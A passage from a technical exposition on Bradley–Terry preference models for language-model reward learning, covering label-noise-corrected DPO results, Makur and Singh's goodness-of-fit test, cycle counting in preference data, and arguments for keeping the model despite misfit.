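The true flip rate was unknown for the dialogues in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so the researchers tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. They measured each method's improvement over the starting model in win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. For Llama-2-7B with GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 51% with the corrected loss, 46% with DPO and 39% with conservative DPO. These results have no error bars and come from models that are small by today's standards. The film-review test was also an easy one for the method, because the flips were uniformly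 random and the loss used the exact rate. Real mistakes are probably more common on confusing pairs, for which a single flip rate is the wrong correction.

### Testing whether the model fits

The comparisons can also show whether the Bradley–Terry model holds. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, build a test from the random walk of Rank Centrality. Let $s_i$ be the long-run share of time that the walk spends on item $i$. Under the model, every pair satisfies

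$$(s_i+s_j)\,p_{ij} = s_i,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$. The test adds up the squared violations of this equation and rejects the model if the total is too large.

With $N$ items and $k$ comparisons of every pair, the test can detect departures of order $1/\sqrt{Nk}$, measured roughly as the root-mean-square error in the win probabilities. Makur and Singh prove that no test can detect departures of a smaller order. With 100 items and 12 comparisons per pair, $1/\sqrt{Nk}$ is about 0.03, whereas the vote share of a single evenly matched pair has a standard error of 0.14. The test can detect such small departures because it pools violations across many pairs.

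The theory does not give a usable cut-off, so Makur and Singh compute one from data. One method simulates many datasets from Bradley–Terry models and takes the 95th percentile of the test statistic. The other reverses randomly chosen cycles in the real data. Under the model, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equals the chance that all three results go the other way, which is equivalent to zero curl. The reversals therefore produce datasets that look as if they came from the model. The two cut-offs were close in their experiments.

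They applied the test to two sports. In one-day cricket between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017, the statistic exceeded the cut-off for most time windows, partly because teams win more often at home. For 15 American football teams from 2001 to 2016, the model fitted well over a few seasons but not over many, probably because teams' strengths change.

Preference data for language models are harder to test. A dataset with two responses per prompt contains no triangles, so no cycle can appear in it at the level of individual responses. For one triangle whose preferences form a cycle with probabilities of 0.6, each pair needs about 33 labels for the estimated curl to be 1.96 standard errors from zero. With one label per pair, a developer can instead count cyclic triangles over many prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expected share of cyclic triangles is at most 25%, which occurs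 when the three responses are equally good. If every triangle had the 0.6 preferences, the expected share would be 28%, and distinguishing that from 25% takes about 800 prompts. Many preferences that violate the model produce a share below 25%, so a low count doesn't confirm the model. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from real data to future work.

No test of this kind can detect that annotators differ. In the example with gaps of 5 and −2, the model fits the pooled labels perfectly with a gap of −0.12, because with only two responses a single gap can match any preference rate strictly between 0 and 1.

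### The case for keeping the model

The simplest reason to use the Bradley–Terry model even when the labels do not follow it is that it has fewer parameters to estimate than a more flexible model. With enough labels, maximum likelihood with $d$ free parameters has an average excess loss of about $d/(2n)$ from estimation error. For ten items and 450 labels, this is about 0.010 for the Bradley–Terry model, which has nine free parameters. A model with a separate win probability for each of the 45 pairs can fit any preferences, including cycles, but its excess loss is about 0.050. Suppose every true win probability is 0.6 or 0.4, arranged in as many cycles as possible. The Bradley–Terry model's misfit then adds at most 0.020, the loss from predicting an even split for every pair. Its total excess loss is at most about 0.030, so it still predicts new labels better on average, and does so until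 there are about 900 labels.

The same comparison favours simple models for language-model responses. For a reward model with 4,096 weights and 100,000 labels, the formula gives an estimation loss of 0.020, compared with a misfit loss of 0.0134 on the 0.6 cycle. Estimation loss is larger than misfit loss up to about 150,000 labels. Misfit loss is proportional to the square of the curl, so halving the curl of the 0.6 cycle reduces it to about a quarter.

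Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The score of $y$ is then $\ln\bigl(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\bigr)$, as in the simplest best-of-$N$ case. A developer can meet this condition by taking chosen responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model. The scores then describe how the strong model differs from the weak one, which may not be what people prefer. If annotators produce each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

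Simple alternatives are not clearly better. Thurstone's model also assigns one score per response, so it can't represent cycles either. Estimating a separate win probability for every pair gives no way to rank responses outside the dataset, which a policy needs. Even if the preferences contain cycles, the policy must still produce a response, and the fitted scores give a way to choose one.

The defence is strongest for predicting labels on the kinds of pairs that annotators compared. Makur and Singh show that a departure of order $1/\sqrt N$ from the model can make the fitted ranking disagree with a ranking by average win probability. Policy training can also magnify the model's error. The root-mean-square error in the gaps for the 0.6 cycle is 0.33. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for χPO, an error of that size could misstate the score of a policy that always gives a response with a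 reference probability of 0.01 by up to 3.3 units, ten times as much. More labels would reduce estimation error but not this error.
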